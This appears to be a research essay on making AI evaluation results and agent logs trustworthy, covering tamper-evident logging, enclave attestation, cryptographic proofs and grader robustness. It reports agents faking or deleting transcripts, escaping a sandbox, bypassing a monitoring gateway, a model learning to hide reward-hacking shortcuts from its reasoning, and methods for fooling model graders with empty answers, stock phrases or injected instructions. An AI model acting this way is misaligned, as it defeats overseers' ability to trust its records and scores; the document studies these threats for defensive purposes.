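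Agents have already tried to alter records of their own behaviour. In 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. Brömme (2026) reports in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found attempts to fake, edit or delete transcripts, and a few successful demonstrations of faked tool calls.

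Several designs published in 2026 are meant to make agents' logs more reliable, but they assume different attackers. The Agent Flight Recorder chains and anchors a detailed record of each action. NovaFabric signs and timestamps the record of a whole session. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls on a separate computer and logs each decision in a hash chain.

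| Design | Assumed attacker | What has to remain trustworthy | Attacks that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | Someone who takes over the agent's computer at some point | At least one of the following: the anchors, the verifiers' keys and monitoring, or an outside copy of the log | False entries after the takeover; actions that bypass the recorder |
| NovaFabric | Anyone outside a list of trusted parties who changes the record later | The recording software, the holder of the signing key, the timestamp service, the public log and its witnesses, and the storage | The key holder signs a false record |
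| aiAuthZ | The agent, and anyone who can place text where it will read it | The gateway's computer and keys | Someone with full control of the gateway rewrites its log before any outside anchor; the agent uses tools that bypass the gateway |

aiAuthZ is the most direct fit for a company worried about its own agents, because the agent has no credentials for the computer that runs the gateway. But an agent can still bypass the gateway. When Kodathala left two agent programs' built-in tools switched on, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway.

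NovaFabric suits a company that trusts its key holder and wants to detect changes others make later. Signed records can still be incomplete. In ten test scenarios, NovaFabric captured all expected model calls and all expected calls through a standard tool interface, but its completeness averaged only about 65% across all expected kinds of evidence.

The Agent Flight Recorder comes closest to treating the company as an attacker, since Bindschaedler and colleagues designed it for disputes in which the operator may want to alter past records. Its anchors would help an auditor who suspects that the company changed old entries, but they don't help if the company kept an action away from the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues say explicitly that completeness is not a goal, though they suggest running the gateway in trusted hardware to make it harder to bypass.

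*Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a system in which each outside service that an agent uses signs a receipt for the interaction, encrypts it for the agent's owner, and publishes it in a log that witnesses also sign. An agent that leaves a payment out of its own log can't remove the payment service's receipt. The system works only for services that take part, and it doesn't cover actions inside the company's own systems.

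### A complete record of uninformative reasoning

Some logs include the model's chain of thought. A reviewer may read it to check whether the model took a shortcut, meaning it earned a good score without doing the task properly. A training run at Google shows how this record can become less informative even if every word is authentic.

In that run, a penalty for shortcuts also accidentally acted on the model's written reasoning, according to Dragan and Popa (2026) in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise reflects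 the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and was not used for any model Google released, so the figures may not apply to other models.

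These transcripts would have passed every hash-chain check, and they could have contained everything the model wrote. But a reviewer who searched them for suspicious words would have concluded that the model was improving. The solutions still contained evidence of the shortcuts, so a reviewer would have had to examine what the model did as well as what it wrote.

### What the law and the standards require

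Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't require hash chains, anchors or any other cryptographic protection. Zhao adds that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. An ordinary file that an administrator can edit might therefore satisfy it. The article also applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably doesn't cover the log of a benchmark test on a general-purpose model.

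An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, will give more detail on logging. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the standard's scope as common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, for use alongside a risk management system. That scope doesn't mention tampering. The standard reached its final-draft stage in August 2026, and *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists plans for European and German versions. The standard does not itself create a legal duty, so it has no compliance date like those in the AI Act. A separate European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was still awaiting approval in late September 2026.

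A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, goes further on integrity by requiring agents' audit records to be tamper-evident, although a draft of this kind has no legal force. Zhao notes that the draft's minimum list of fields includes the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. A log could therefore meet this minimum and remain intact, but still not show who received a confidential document that the agent emailed.

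## What trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs add to the attacker's cost

A company can still write a false score into a log it has anchored. Two newer methods make that harder. In one, a processor signs the score with a key that the company isn't supposed to be able to read. In the other, the company has to supply a mathematical proof that its model gave the answers.

### Tying a score to a model, a test and a program

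Let M be the file of model weights, D the test set, P the harness and grader, and R the result. A signer can tie them together by signing their fingerprints along with the result:

(H(M), H(D), H(P), R).

Without seeing the weights, a customer can check that the statement about the score and a later statement about the model on sale contain the same H(M).

The company's own signature adds little protection against tampering, since the company can sign a false result. A signature is useful only if the signer can't sign a result that the program didn't produce.

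### Attestation step by step

Many server processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave. The processor shields it from the machine's other software, including the administrator's. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an evaluation around Amazon's version, Nitro Enclaves. It works as follows:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image. A security chip computes a fingerprint of the firmware and the image, called the measurement.
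2. The enclave creates a new pair of keys. The chip signs a statement containing the measurement and the public key, using a secret key from the hardware maker.
3. The company and the auditor check the maker's signature and compare the measurement with that of an image they trust. If both checks succeed, they can send secrets to the enclave.
4. The company encrypts its model for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts the test items and grading code. Neither can read the other's files.
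5. The enclave decrypts everything, computes the fingerprints, runs the test and produces a single overall score.
6. The chip signs a statement containing the fingerprints and the score, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

An outsider can then check the final statement in the same way without trusting the company, but must still trust the hardware maker and whoever inspected the software. A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is sound. If the grader has one of the flaws that BenchJack exploited, the chip will sign the inflated score.

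Customers can use the same mechanism. A second enclave loads the model only if its fingerprint matches the audited model's, and each reply comes with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit score. Secretly substituting another model then requires defeating the enclave.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They ran the model on ordinary processor cores because Nitro Enclaves could not use a graphics processor (GPU).

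| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%, but it needed a larger machine, which made it 2.2 times as expensive. The paper also reports a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for ordinary cores outside an enclave. At the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave that includes a GPU to reduce the overhead to about 5 times.

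Despite these multiples, a test in the enclave can still be inexpensive. If each of 500 items takes 1,000 tokens, the whole test costs $29 in the enclave and 60 cents on the GPU. The delay is a bigger problem, because the test takes about three days in the enclave and about 40 minutes on the GPU. Agents that use far more tokens on each task would be impractical to test this way.

An enclave can certify that it made the compressed model from the full one, which rules out swapping in a different model, but the full model may still score differently. Here the two scores differed by 7.5 percentage points, partly because of other differences in the set-up.

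### The published price of defeating an enclave

Three studies from autumn 2025 attacked enclaves by placing a device between the processor and its memory. *Battering RAM* came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, *WireTap* from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and *TEE.fail* from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix.

| Study | Equipment cost | Enclave technologies defeated | Access needed |
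|---|---|---|---|
| *Battering RAM* | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Brief physical access |
| *WireTap* | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Physical access and control of the server's software |
| *TEE.fail* | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the server's software |

These prices cover parts, not the time specialists spent developing the attacks. But *WireTap* and *TEE.fail* extracted keys used for attestation, and anyone with such a key can sign statements about software that never ran. A forger could therefore spread the cost of one successful attack over many false scores, until the maker learned of the theft and revoked the key.

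*TEE.fail* also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, which relies partly on the CPU in the same machine. This matters for the cheaper version of Attestable Audits, because Schnabl and colleagues name Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Nvidia's H100 as suitable platforms. They also suggest running an audit on several makers' hardware, so that a forger would have to defeat all of it. This adds less protection if similar equipment can defeat both Intel's and AMD's hardware.

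Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia's white paper on the H100 also puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

### When the attacker owns the machine

The chipmakers' position is reasonable for the customer they mostly have in mind, a business that rents servers and worries about hackers or other tenants. To reach the hardware, a stranger would have to get into a guarded data centre, and the guards are a better defence against that than the chip.

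A company that falsifies its own evaluation owns the server, controls its software, and can work unobserved for as long as it likes. The exclusion therefore removes the attacker with the strongest motive from the threat model. In the earlier example of a $10 million gain, spending $100,000 on specialist staff and equipment would take only 1% of the gain. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-4 audits, which are meant to withstand a determined cheat, to rely on hardware attestation. Those audits would therefore need protection that these products didn't offer in 2025.

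Who has custody of the machine can matter more than which chip is in it. The Attestable Audits prototype ran on Amazon's servers, so an AI company would have had to break into Amazon's data centre or get help from someone inside to attack the hardware physically. Schnabl and colleagues claim that memory encryption keeps physical attackers out of the enclave. The three later studies give reason to doubt this as a general rule, although their attacks were on Intel's and AMD's technologies, not Nitro. If Amazon tested one of its own models this way, it would own the model, the machine and the signing hardware.

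### The tachograph

Regulators have faced this problem before with the digital tachograph, which records how long a lorry or coach driver has been driving and resting. The device stays in a vehicle run by a company that may earn more if the record is false. This makes it a closer precedent for an AI company's own logging hardware than a smartcard, whose owner usually wants it to work.

ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) explains how laboratories should rate attacks on tachographs and other devices in protective cases. Like the smartcard guidance, it gives one score for developing an attack and another for repeating it, then adds the two. When ENISA published this version, the EU's certification group had endorsed it but the European Commission had not yet made it binding.

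The annex on tachographs describes two attacks. In one, an attacker learns a PIN by recording the keypad's sound or electromagnetic signals. In the other, an attacker looks inside the device through the printer paper opening. ENISA scores neither attack, but it tells the laboratory to consider how hard it would be to hide a recording device, and to add points if the manufacturer has filled the opening with resin. The annex does not discuss feeding an intact tachograph false readings from its motion sensor, which would produce the same kind of untruthful record as the falsified agent logs in *Hearsay*.

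Under the general scale in the same document, ownership affects the rating. Suppose an expert takes up to a month to develop an attack on a sealed recorder, and a proficient person can then repeat it within a day.

| Factor | Developing the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 | 2 |
| Expertise | 2 | 1 |
| Knowledge (public) | 0 | 0 |
| One fully working device | 4 | 4 |
| Specialised equipment | 3 | 4 |
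| Window of opportunity (unlimited) | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **11** |

The sum is 23, which falls between 16 and 24.5, so the recorder resists only attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential. An outsider could develop the attack on their own recorder, but would then need up to a day with someone else's. That access adds 3 points, bringing the total to 26, which is Moderate.

The haulage company gets no points for opportunity because ENISA defines unlimited access as access without any risk of detection, which describes a company's own garage or data centre well. But the scale still overstates the owner's effort, because 8 of the 23 points are for buying or otherwise obtaining the device, which an owner already has. Without those points the total is 15, which is only Basic. A laboratory rating a device that records its owner's conduct should probably leave those 8 points out.

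### Proofs that don't depend on the hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets a reader verify that a statement is true without seeing the secret behind it, which for an evaluation is the model's weights. The most common type, the zkSNARK, is short and quick to check but takes a lot of computing to produce.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave an early demonstration. The company first converts its model into a long list of arithmetic constraints that hold only if every step of the calculation is correct. It publishes the fingerprint of the weights, H(W), and runs the test. For each input x and output y, it then proves that

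there are weights W with fingerprint H(W) such that f(x, W) = y.

A reader who has all the proofs can compare the outputs with the right answers and calculate the score. If the company wants to keep the outputs private, it can produce a further proof that they result in the published score.

The proof system is designed to work even if the company controls the computer and lies, so owning the machine gives the company no advantage. To pass off a false answer as the model's, it would have to break the cryptography, find an error in the software, or persuade readers to accept a proof of the wrong statement.

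Customers can also challenge past replies at random, as South and colleagues suggest. The provider must then prove that each challenged reply came from weights with the published fingerprint. If a provider uses a cheaper model for 10% of replies, 30 random challenges have about a 96% chance of including at least one of those replies. Because the challenge comes after the reply, the provider can't use the genuine model only for requests that will be checked, as it can with well-known test questions.

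### How large a model can be proved

In 2024, generating cryptographic proofs took too long for any useful language model. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to generate a proof for a single token from a model with 250,000 parameters. At that rate, proving 500 one-token answers one after another would take 16 days. The largest models proved since then have more than a million times as many parameters.

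*zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, produced cryptographic proofs for replies from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which can prove replies from a model with 400 billion parameters. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a system for models of about 32 billion parameters, and Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) described one intended to work with the software that companies already use to run their models.

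| System | Model | Reported cost of proving | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | Tiny models |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Up to 13 billion | Under 15 minutes per inference | Approximates some of the model's functions |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds, without a GPU | Small models |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active per token | About 110 tokens per second on one GPU | At most 1,024 tokens, no random sampling |
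| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds, or 6.4 cents, for 4,096 tokens | Can leak the weights |
| FlashProve-Next, 2026 | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds of GPU time | Small models for complete proofs |

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf, an earlier system than FlashProve, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. That speed is not directly comparable to FlashProve's 110 tokens per second, which includes the prompt. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one new token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard.

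Proving is still much slower than running the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 72 to 94 times, and Solberg puts Sable's at 41 to 50 times. Proving every reply to customers is therefore too expensive, but proving the answers in a test is affordable. With Sable, proving 500 answers of 4,096 tokens each would cost $32 and take about 13 hours on one GPU.

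Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, or 40 such tests, and recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights.

### Whether the proved model is the model on sale

Companies normally run models with floating-point arithmetic, in which small rounding differences can change a word and then everything after it. FlashProve and Sable instead prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's whole-number version at every position. A mismatch is therefore evidence of substitution only if the provider has agreed to serve the whole-number version.

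The effect on scores may be small. Sable's whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and within 1.7 points on school mathematics. But for a third model, the most likely next token differed at almost 14% of positions. A company could publish a proved score for the whole-number version and sell the ordinary one, and its customers would have to trust that the two were similar. Song's approach would remove this gap, but so far its complete proofs cover only a small model.

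A proof that the model gave certain answers also leaves out much of the evaluation. South and colleagues note that if a test asks a model to write code, proving the score privately means proving that the code ran and what it produced, which is much harder. An agent's test may involve hundreds of commands and web pages, and proofs of the model's calls would not show that the harness passed on the commands' real results. Attestation is better suited to covering the harness and grader, because an enclave can run them as ordinary programs. An evaluator could combine proofs with attestation, but the harness would again be exposed to whoever owns the machine.

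An attacker is most likely to defeat a proof system through its software. Solberg puts the chance that a false proof passes at about 1 in 10³¹ per attempt, which is too low for repeated attempts to succeed. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that their protocol is sound. But Help Net Security notes that the paper, the Lean version and the fast program people would use might not match exactly. None of these works estimates how long a skilled team would need to find a mismatch it could exploit, so the effort this attack requires is unknown.

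### True statements about a poor test

An attested or proved score can be correct and still mislead. South and colleagues acknowledge that a verified result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The attestation or proof would be just as valid if the model had trained on the test items or deliberately underperformed. Encrypting the items for the enclave makes such training less likely if the items are new and the auditor keeps them secret, but it doesn't prevent deliberate underperformance.

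An attacker can run an evaluation several times and report only the best result, which is cheaper than attacking the hardware and leaves every published signature genuine. In the earlier example, publishing the best of ten runs raised a score by about 3.4 percentage points. Those ten runs would cost about $290 in the prototype's enclave, less than the maximum price of the equipment in *TEE.fail*, and would need no specialists.

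In principle, the public log should expose this, because the enclave publishes each result itself. But the machine's owner can disconnect it from the network or turn it off before a bad result gets out. The threat model used by Schnabl and colleagues excludes attacks that only block communication. Registering every run in advance, as suggested earlier, would close this gap if the enclave also included the run's number in its signed statement. Readers of the log could then see which runs had no result, and repeated claims of power failure would soon become hard to believe.

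## Whether criteria for fixed software work for learned systems

An AI evaluation can involve three models: the one under test, one that grades its answers, and one that checks the logs for signs of problems. Common Criteria was developed around products whose behaviour programmers write in code. A model gets its behaviour from training on data, so attack potential points may not mean the same for a model as for a smartcard.

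### Ordinary parts and learned parts

Much of an evaluation is ordinary software, including the harness, the log store and the device that holds the signing keys. A laboratory can rate attacks on these parts as it rates attacks on a firewall, because their code determines their behaviour. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) supports this view. It says conventional testing is still the right method for passwords, cloud services and stored model files, since breaking into any of these may compromise the AI system too. Of the eight kinds of flaw that BenchJack exploited in benchmarks, only one depended on learned behaviour, which was that grading models follow instructions hidden in an answer.

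Part of a learned model is ordinary software. ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025) points out that the code of a neural network is generic and fairly simple, so it has fewer errors than most software. Failures come mainly from the parameter values the network learned in training, which are nearly impossible to test systematically.

An attack can cross from the learned part of a system to the fixed software. If a grading model has permission to write to the log store, a tested model could hide an instruction in its answer that gets the grader to delete a log entry. Whether the grader follows the instruction depends on its training, but removing the permission closes this path regardless, and a laboratory can check the removal with its usual methods. It makes sense to fix such permissions before rating how easily someone can fool the grader.

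For the learned parts, it helps to look separately at five premises of Common Criteria testing:

- The target is fixed and identified.
- A specification says what counts as a violation.
- An attack works or fails repeatably.
- The developer can repair a flaw, and the laboratory can check the repair.
- The effort of an attack splits into factors with stable values.

### A fixed and identified target

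Patel argues that certifying one fixed version works poorly for learned components, because every change to their weights creates a new version. Certification takes months to years and often costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. A company that updates its grading model every month would always be using a version that no laboratory had finished examining.

A model used as a grader does not have to be updated every month. An evaluator who runs it on its own machines can keep the same weights file for years and confirm the file is unchanged by checking its cryptographic hash, which makes the model as easy to identify as a firewall.

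Deciding what else belongs to the target is harder. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on model graders, reports that changing the prompt template alone can shift a grader's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They gave graders empty answers, such as a single colon or the word "Solution", along with the correct answer for comparison. On school mathematics problems, the model Qwen2.5-72B passed 88% of the empty answers when its prompt included the question and none when the prompt omitted it.

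A certificate that named only the weights would cover both of these graders. The certified target also has to include the prompt, the sampling settings and the software that runs the model, since each can change the result. Patel recommends that certified devices have a command that reports whether they are still in the certified configuration. An evaluator could similarly store fingerprints of the grader's weights and prompt with each score.

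An evaluator that reaches a grader through another company's service can't fingerprint the grader's weights, so the first premise fails unless the provider supplies an attestation or a proof. Patel says that products that change constantly could be certified through the process that produces each version or through a small core that rarely changes, but that neither approach is workable yet.

### A specification of what counts as a violation

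Firewall requirements are mostly lists, such as the encryption methods a firewall must support, and a laboratory can test each item separately. Patel doubts that anyone knows what the equivalent requirement for a classifier would be. ETSI explains that developers often use machine learning because a task is too complex to specify completely, which leaves testers without an objective standard. For example, if two experts disagree about whether an essay deserves six or seven points, a grade of seven is hardly evidence of manipulation.

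However, a laboratory can recognise some manipulation without knowing the right grade for every answer. For example, a grader that accepts a colon as the solution to a mathematics problem has failed. For subtler attacks, the laboratory can compare two answers with the same content but different styles, which should get the same grade. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) describes an attack that tries to exploit a grader's sensitivity to style by rewriting an answer's style while preserving its meaning. ETSI includes this kind of comparison, called metamorphic testing, among its test methods. Somebody still has to confirm that the meaning hasn't changed, and if another model does that, it may also be wrong.

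Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose a broader definition of a violation. An attacker has penetrated an AI system if, under a stated threat model, they can feasibly make it behave in a way that defeats one of its operational objectives. In their example, an attacker plants instructions in material that is later retrieved by an assistant that sorts security alerts. The assistant then downgrades a serious incident instead of passing it to a person, even though the attacker hasn't broken into anything. A model that reads audit logs is open to the same attack, because the agent under investigation may have written much of the log.

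This definition usefully excludes ordinary mistakes, but it depends on how precise the objective is. "Flag every deleted file" can be tested, but "notice suspicious behaviour" is too vague. The second premise therefore holds for clear violations but not for grades on which competent people disagree.

### Attacks that work only some of the time

Attacks on models are often less predictable than the paperclip attack on the payment terminal, which either reaches the data line or misses it. ETSI warns that one failure in a test run doesn't prove a learned system has a fault, because some rate of error is normal.

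Zhao and colleagues measured how often graders passed ten different empty answers on five sets of questions.

| Grader | Average share passed | Highest share for one empty answer on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

All five models are old, and newer ones may be better graders. But larger models aren't necessarily safer. Among Qwen2.5 models that were reasonably good at grading, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters passed the fewest empty answers, and those with 32 and 72 billion passed more.

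The same attack can also work on one task and fail on another. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested models that flag harmful text, a task closer to reading logs than to grading answers. One set of forgeries never worked on a model called JEV when it was screening users' input, but got 19–29% of the phishing emails it would otherwise have flagged past it. Another attack made Llama Guard 3, which was built for safety screening, miss 62% of the phishing emails it normally caught, but made Prompt Guard 2 more likely to flag text. A rating from one task or model is therefore poor evidence about another.

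Even so, an attack's success rate can be repeatable when the result of a single attempt is not. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, ran each of its fixed attacks four times, and the standard deviation of the success rate never exceeded 5.7 percentage points. And in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, an attack that combined several kinds of manipulation succeeded every time against three small open models.

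A forger who wants a higher average doesn't need any particular answer to fool the grader. GPT-4o, acting as the grader, accepted one stock phrase as correct on 53.6% of the school mathematics problems. A model that gave this phrase as its answer to 500 such problems would score about 54% without solving any of them. If the grader's errors are independent, the standard deviation of that score is about two percentage points. The attack therefore raises the overall score almost as reliably as editing the stored score would, although anyone who read the answers would notice it immediately.

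ETSI recommends weighting each test case by how often it would occur in normal use. That is sensible for measuring ordinary reliability, but it would greatly understate the danger from an attacker, who can choose the rare inputs that fool the model.

### What an unreliable attack costs

If each attempt costs c and has an independent chance p of succeeding, an attacker who keeps trying will spend c/p on average before the first success. To have a chance q of succeeding at least once, the attacker needs

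n ≥ ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

attempts. The table assumes that each attempt costs 10 cents.

| Chance of success per attempt | Average cost of one success | Attempts for a 95% chance | Cost of those attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 | 29 | $2.90 |
| 1% | $10 | 299 | $29.90 |
| 0.1% | $100 | 2,995 | $299.50 |
| 0.01% | $1,000 | 29,956 | $2,995.60 |

At $0.10 per attempt, an attacker who can keep trying will probably get past a grader that blocks 99% of attempts after spending about $30. The grader in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) did much better than the older graders above, rejecting over 90% of manipulative answers, such as demands for a passing grade. But if even 5% of such answers pass, one success costs $2 on average.

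Common Criteria can already handle attacks that depend on chance. Its example of guessing a door code uses the average time guessing takes. Someone who tries every code once is certain to find the right one, but an attacker trying to fool a learned grader has no such guarantee. Sending the same answer again may produce the same verdict every time, so the attacker must vary the attempts, and even then they may not be independent.

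A laboratory could deal with this by stating the chance of success its rating is based on, such as 95%. If each attempt takes a second, 299 attempts take about five minutes and score 0 points for time. If each attempt is a four-hour agent run, 299 consecutive runs take about 50 days and score 7 points.

Limiting the number of attempts helps far more than making each one expensive. With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker who gets only three attempts has about a 3% chance of succeeding. Watching for failed attempts also helps. If each failure has an independent chance d of exposing the attacker, the chance of succeeding before being caught is

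p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With p at 1%, this is about 50% if d is also 1% and about 9% if d is 10%. Doubling the price per attempt would only raise the cost of a likely success from $30 to $60.

Extra attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had one language model attack another that was working as an agent, and let the attacker see the agent's earlier responses. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round, but 7.9–16.8% of the time when the attacker had 15 rounds. Much of this increase could come from repetition alone, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. Because the targets were agents, the result is more relevant to a tested model that reads outside material during its test than to a grader.

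The success rate is uncertain. If 100 attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and one success could cost as little as $3 on average. The measured rate can also be too high, because researchers often use another model to decide whether an attack worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrected for these models' false alarms and found that the success rates of several attacks fell significantly. If an attack appears to succeed 1% of the time but only a fifth of those successes are real, the average cost of a real success rises from $10 to $50. A laboratory should therefore have people check a sample of the apparent successes before using the rate in a rating.

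### Repairs that can be checked

When a conventional program has a flaw, an engineer can often find the faulty lines, change them and run the attack again. A learned system has no such lines to change, and ETSI warns that developers may have to rebuild a model completely and that improving one aspect can make another worse.

Zhao and colleagues nevertheless repaired a grader. They had a model write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong answers. They added them to 160,000 ordinary graded answers and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. The original model passed 12.6% of the empty answers, and the repaired one passed 0.1%. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, since a version trained on those alone passed 1.1%, but adding the fragments reduced the worst result from 11.5% to 2.9%.

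None of the ten empty answers used in the test appeared among the added fragments, so the repaired grader hadn't just memorised them. Its agreement with human graders was also as good as GPT-4o's. This is good evidence that developers can repair at least some learned flaws without making the model worse at grading.

Other apparent fixes were unreliable. Asking the grader to reason before deciding, and taking a majority vote of five attempts, cut the average share of empty answers that Qwen2.5-72B passed from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Withholding the question from the grader worked very well for school mathematics but much less well for general reasoning, where the grader often needs the question to judge the answer. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, one of the two most effective defences in a large comparison made the grader less accurate on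 honest answers, and the other took a lot of computing.

Checking that a repaired grader works is harder than repairing it. Blocking phrases known to fool a grader isn't enough, because Zhao and colleagues could find new ones automatically by searching for text with a similar meaning. GPT-4o wrongly passed one of these on 16.1% of school mathematics problems. They don't report this result for the repaired grader, so it is unclear how well the repair would withstand the same search.

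Defences for AI agents have often failed when the attacker adapted. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested five defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks on an agent, and got past four of them by generating new attacks for each defence. A laboratory that only repeated the fixed attacks would have approved all five. The benchmark repairs described earlier showed the same problem in mostly ordinary software, so it isn't unique to models.

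The reason for a rejection also matters. Patel says that a device doesn't pass a test if it rejects a bad certificate because of an unrelated error. It is much harder to establish why a grader rejected an answer. It may reject a manipulative answer because it detected the manipulation, or only because the answer was short, in which case a longer version might succeed.

The fourth premise can hold in a weaker form. After a repair, a laboratory can report that an attacker with a stated budget, who knew about the defence and could adapt to it, succeeded at no more than a certain rate. The laboratory would need to test the whole grader again, not just the behaviour the developer meant to change, which takes more work than checking a software patch. Like conventional software testing, this can't prove that no flaws remain.

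### Stable values for time and expertise

The fifth premise is that an analyst can assign values to the time, skill, information, access and equipment that an attack needs, and that these values will stay accurate for a while. AI assistance makes this premise less safe, even for ordinary software. In the earlier signing-key example, an expert needed a month to extract the key. An AI tool might let a proficient person do the same work in a week, which would lower the values for both time and skill.

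| Factor | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 7 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **25 (Beyond High)** | **19 (Moderate)** |

A device that had met AVA_VAN.5 would now fail both AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5. But even if AI help removed every point for time and expertise, the attack would still rate Moderate, at 15 points, because the attacker would need the manufacturer's confidential information, a couple of weeks with the device and specialised equipment.

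AI help would lower the score far more for an attack that is difficult only because it takes time and skill. The earlier example of a lone expert who needs over six months, with public information and a laptop, also scored 25. With the same AI help, it would score 4, which fails every level. Two devices with the same total today could therefore have very different totals in a year.

An analyst may also set the value for time too high because nobody has found an attack yet. Suppose experts review a published digital signature method for two years without finding a weakness, and then an AI model working with one researcher finds an attack in 60 hours, using $100,000 worth of computing.

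On the general Common Criteria scale, 60 hours scores 1 point for time. If an analyst had concluded from two years of unsuccessful review that an attack would take more than six months, they would have given it 19. The scale has no factor for computing costs, so the $100,000 is harder to score. Counting it as specialised equipment adds 4 points.

Even a real case like this wouldn't show that a less skilled person could have found the attack, since a researcher worked with the model. It also wouldn't show how much faster the model was than people would have been, because two years of review isn't two years of continuous work. One success would be little evidence of how often such attempts fail. An attack on published mathematics would be weak evidence about extracting a key from a physical device or altering a log on a guarded server.

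Defenders of the scale can reply that ratings have never been permanent, since publishing an attack also lowers that attack's rating. A commercial AI model would already count as standard equipment, because attackers can easily buy access to one. An analyst could therefore assume that every attacker has one and score only the time and skill they would still need when using it. The rating should include the date and the AI tools assumed. This seems workable, but laboratories would have to repeat their estimates whenever much better models appear, which may happen several times during a five-year certificate.

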